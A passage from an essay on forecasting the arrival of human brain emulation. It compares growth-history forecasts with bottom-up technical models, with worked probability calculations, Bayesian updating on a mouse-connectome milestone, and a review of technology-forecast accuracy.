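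The table shows this calculation for 2100. Both columns use the value of J from the earlier example that combined several growth models, and the other figures are only illustrative. The first column is for someone who still expects emulation to arrive before human-level AI, and the second is for someone who expects AI first.

| | Emulation first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jump by 2100 (J) | 33% | 33% |
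| Chance that emulation causes it (c) | 70% | 5% |
| Chance of emulation if something else causes it (a) | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of emulation without a jump (b) | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of emulation by 2100** | **32%** | **24%** |

For the first column the sum is:

0.33 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 0.32

and for the second:

0.33 × 0.05 + 0.33 × 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 0.24

The totals are fairly close but have different sources. In the first column, nearly three-quarters of the total comes from emulations that cause the jump. In the second column, such emulations contribute less than two percentage points, and about two-thirds of the total comes from emulations that follow a jump caused by something else.

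For someone who expects AI first, the most important uncertainty is therefore a, which depends on whether AI mainly speeds up neuroscience or mainly removes the demand for emulations. The total in the second column rises to 37% if a is 90% and falls to 11% if a is 10%, and we can't use growth history to choose between these values.

The value of a also determines how much the growth forecast affects the emulation forecast. With a at 50%, raising the chance of a jump from 33% to 53% raises the chance of emulation from 24% to 33%. With a at 10%, the same change raises it only from 11% to 12%, because emulation is then about as likely with a jump as without one. A forecaster who sets a at 10% would therefore learn almost nothing about the date of brain emulation from knowing the exact date of the next growth era.

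## How the two methods compare and what each adds

Growth-based and bottom-up forecasts can both give a date for brain emulation, but the dates are for different events and would change with different evidence. The table compares Hanson's forecast in IEEE Spectrum with Sandberg's model.

| | Growth-based forecast | Bottom-up forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event it dates | A jump in world growth | The first emulation of a human brain |
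| Central date | About 2075 | About 2064 |
| Main inputs | Estimates of past output, and the number of doublings in each era | Computing prices, the detail required, and guesses about scanning and neuroscience |
| What it ignores | Whether anyone can scan or model a brain, and what causes the jump | Slumps, population decline, and AI that removes the demand for emulations |
| News that would make it earlier | World growth well above its recent rate for several years | A cheap wiring map of a whole mouse brain, or an emulated fly that learns |
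| News that would make it later | More decades of steady or slowing growth | Evidence that emulation needs the chemistry inside cells, or computing prices that stop falling |

Both methods have serious omissions. The date of 2075 does not depend on whether a human brain can ever be scanned, and the date of 2064 does not depend on whether world population starts to shrink.

### Do 2064 and 2075 confirm each other?

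The two dates are only eleven years apart and in the right order, since emulations would have to become cheap before they could speed up growth. But unrelated guesses would often come this close. Suppose each method could have given any central date from 2030 to 2130, all equally likely. The chance that the two dates differ by eleven years or less is then

1 − (1 − 11/100)² ≈ 21%

The real chance of a match was higher, because Hanson had published ten sample dates, seven of which were still in the future when Sandberg wrote: 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072, 2075, 2120 and 2162. About two-thirds of the years from 2030 to 2130 lie within eleven years of at least one of them. Sandberg's other medians would also have matched one of these dates. His 2059, from older computing data, is seven years from 2066, and his 2115, from exponential curves, is five years from 2120.

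Suppose two sound methods would always agree this closely, and two unrelated methods would do so two-thirds of the time. Agreement would then be 1.5 times as likely if the methods were sound, so someone who gave them a 50% chance of being sound should now give them 60%. Even 60% is too high, because sound methods could easily disagree by more than eleven years.

Other growth-based dates match less well. Hanson's argument from savings pointed to about 2150, and Roodman's median is 2047. The forecasters also know one another. In his paper, Sandberg thanks Hanson for encouraging the model and for making him finish writing it up. That doesn't mean Sandberg adjusted his guesses to fit, but it is another reason not to treat the two dates as independent evidence.

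### How both forecasts depend on economic growth

Research budgets grow with the economy, and chip makers can afford better factories when they have more customers. Every bottom-up forecast therefore contains an economic forecast, even if its author never states one.

Hanson criticized an earlier version of Sandberg's model in a blog post, *Computing cost floor soon*. He pointed out that the money available for a project never grows in the model, which seems to imply that economic growth will stop. He also found it implausible that computing prices would soon reach a permanent floor, with artificial computing still far more expensive than brains.

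While computers improve quickly, assuming a fixed budget changes the forecast little. Growth of 3% a year would multiply a budget by 4.4 in fifty years. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing every 6.4 years, a project with a fixed budget could make up for that by waiting about four more years. Once prices stop falling, only a bigger budget helps. A project whose computers are ten times too weak would then need 78 years of 3% growth. Some of the 20% of Sandberg's runs that never produce an emulation would eventually succeed if budgets grew, adding late dates to the forecast.

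Sandberg also leaves out the cost of energy. In some of his runs, the first emulation would use more electricity than the whole world produced when he wrote, so only a much larger economy could power it.

The price of a human wiring map shows how growth and engineering combine. Schons puts the first map at about $100 billion, or 0.0845% of the $118.35 trillion that the world produced in 2025. Suppose somebody will pay for it once it costs 0.01% of a year's world product, which today would be about $12 billion. The share has to fall by a factor of 8.45. If the price of the map stays the same after inflation, growth alone has to do it:

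at 2% a year: ln 8.45 / ln 1.02 ≈ 108 years

at 3% a year: ln 8.45 / ln 1.03 ≈ 72 years

at 4% a year: ln 8.45 / ln 1.04 ≈ 54 years

Cheaper mapping would be much faster. The cost per neuron fell about 12% a year between 1986 and 2025. If the price of a human map fell at that rate and the economy didn't grow at all, the wait would be

ln 8.45 / −ln 0.88 ≈ 17 years

With both together, the wait for the map is 14.5 years at 2% growth and 12.8 years at 4%, so doubling the growth rate shortens it by less than two years.

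But this calculation assumes that mapping costs fall at the same rate however fast the economy grows, even though a growing economy pays for the research that lowers them. Suppose instead that mapping costs fall in proportion to growth, by 8% a year when the economy grows 2% and by 16% when it grows 4%. The wait is then 21 years at 2% growth and 10 years at 4%. If the world economy grows more slowly than expected, both kinds of forecast are likely to be too early, and averaging them won't cancel the error.

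### How well such forecasts have done

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human brain emulation, so the evidence on accuracy comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. They pretended to stand at dates in the past, forecast from the data available then, and compared the results with what happened. Their basic model is

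y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. The shocks add up, so errors grow with time. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the typical error τ years ahead is proportional to

√(τ + τ²/m)

With 39 years of data, the logarithmic error of a forty-year forecast is about 2.5 times that of a ten-year forecast. If a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of two, a forty-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of nearly six.

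Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. The inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend in 150 years. For several decades, experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using trends and expert forecasts side by side.

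Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checking older forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Trend models came closer than experts, though all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. This is a concern because actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often, as Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

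These results support extrapolating a technology's own price, which bottom-up forecasters already do for computing and brain mapping. They don't show that forecasters can date anything from the number of doublings in the farming era, and they don't help with cell models, which have no price record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for technologies without a price record. Experts rate how complex a new technology is and how much each unit needs customising, and the forecaster then uses the cost record of technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind and solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. A forecaster could ask the same questions about brain scanners instead of asking neuroscientists for a date.

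Technologies that gather or process information seem easier to forecast than others. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) rates 81% of its forecasts as at least partly correct, a lenient standard. Of the forecasts about information technologies, 36 of 38 were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 for the rest. Emulation needs both kinds of technology, so forecasts of when there will be enough computing power are probably more reliable than forecasts of when the laboratory work will be done.

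World growth has been hard to forecast over such periods. According to *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016), someone who extrapolated the average growth of the 1950s would have expected 4.0% a year in the 2000s, but growth was actually 2.6%. Six doublings take 106 years at 4.0% and 162 years at 2.6%, so this error alone would shift a date like Hanson's by 56 years.

Recent forecasts of AI mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical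 problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years.

Todd made the same mistake himself. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. Relying on long-run averages will cause this error whenever progress speeds up.

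However, other forecasters did well on similar questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the median for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's review also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Forecasters can badly underestimate a technology and still be right about economic growth, which makes it harder to infer the date of one from the other.

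### Starting with growth and updating on technology

*Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting, recommends combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result for what is known about the case. It gives an example in which the details were a better guide than the trend. The speed at which processors carry out successive steps had risen for decades, but engineers could see that heat and power use would become a problem, and the rise stopped in about 2004. A commenter who checked the industry's roadmaps found that they described the obstacles but also included speed projections that proved far too high, which suggests that even people who knew about the obstacles had trouble predicting when they would take effect.

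A forecaster can use growth history to set a broad starting distribution for the date of emulation, then revise it using technical milestones. Suppose the starting distribution gives a 10% chance of a first human emulation by 2060, a 15% chance between 2060 and 2100, and a 75% chance that it comes later or never. The total of 25% by 2100 is close to the earlier example for someone who expects AI to cause the next jump, and it already includes some judgement about technology.

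The milestone is a complete, corrected wiring map of a mouse brain by the end of 2035. According to Schons, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The forecaster has to judge how likely the map is in each case. Say it is 90% likely if human emulation is coming by 2060, 60% if it is coming between 2060 and 2100, and 35% otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance:

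by 2060: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

2060 to 2100: 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

later or never: 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.2625

The three results add up to 0.4425. Dividing each by that total gives about 20%, 20% and 59%, so finishing the map raises the chance of emulation by 2100 from 25% to 41%. If the map isn't finished by the end of 2035, the same method lowers that chance to 13% and the chance by 2060 from 10% to under 2%.

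The map doesn't raise the chance by more because neuroscientists could finish it and still not know how to model the cells. An emulated fly that learned new behaviour would be stronger evidence, since it would test the cell models as well as the wiring. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If better software makes proofreading cheap and that makes the map possible, the two together raise the chance little more than the map alone does.

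### Why not ignore growth history?

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky argues for leaving out the comparison with past growth eras. He accepts that past cases are a good guide to when students will finish their homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, and when asked, they said that was what usually happened. He argues that this works because there are many such cases and they resemble one another and the next one, whereas growth eras are few and very different. If he had to choose a comparison for self-improving AI, he would pick the origin of life and the first human designs over the invention of farming. He prefers to reason about causes, even if the conclusions are vague.

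In the comments, Hanson replied that his case had never rested on the growth projection alone. He thinks the useful question is how well grounded each side's concepts are and how well other people have done with them. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes his warning that new theories are easy to invent and hard to check on distant subjects, so it is safer to use ones that have worked on familiar subjects. This is a good defence of ordinary economics but a weaker one of counting doublings, which has never successfully predicted a new era.

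A better argument for keeping growth history is that a forecaster who discards it still needs a starting estimate. Someone who began the mouse example with a 50% chance of emulation by 2100, made up of 20% by 2060 and 30% between then and 2100, would finish at 67% instead of 41%. That starting estimate is cautious compared with Sandberg's model, in which about 60% of all runs produce an emulation by 2080. But his figures come largely from his own guesses, and experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. A broad distribution from growth history is a reasonable check on that confidence, though there is a much weaker case for using growth history to set a central date.

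Growth history adds little to an estimate of the chance of a first emulation by 2050, because the era calculation gives only a 14% chance of any jump in growth by then, and AI is a more likely cause than emulation. It is more useful for dates after 2100, when price trends in computing and mapping are too uncertain to help much and growth history is one of the few other sources of evidence.
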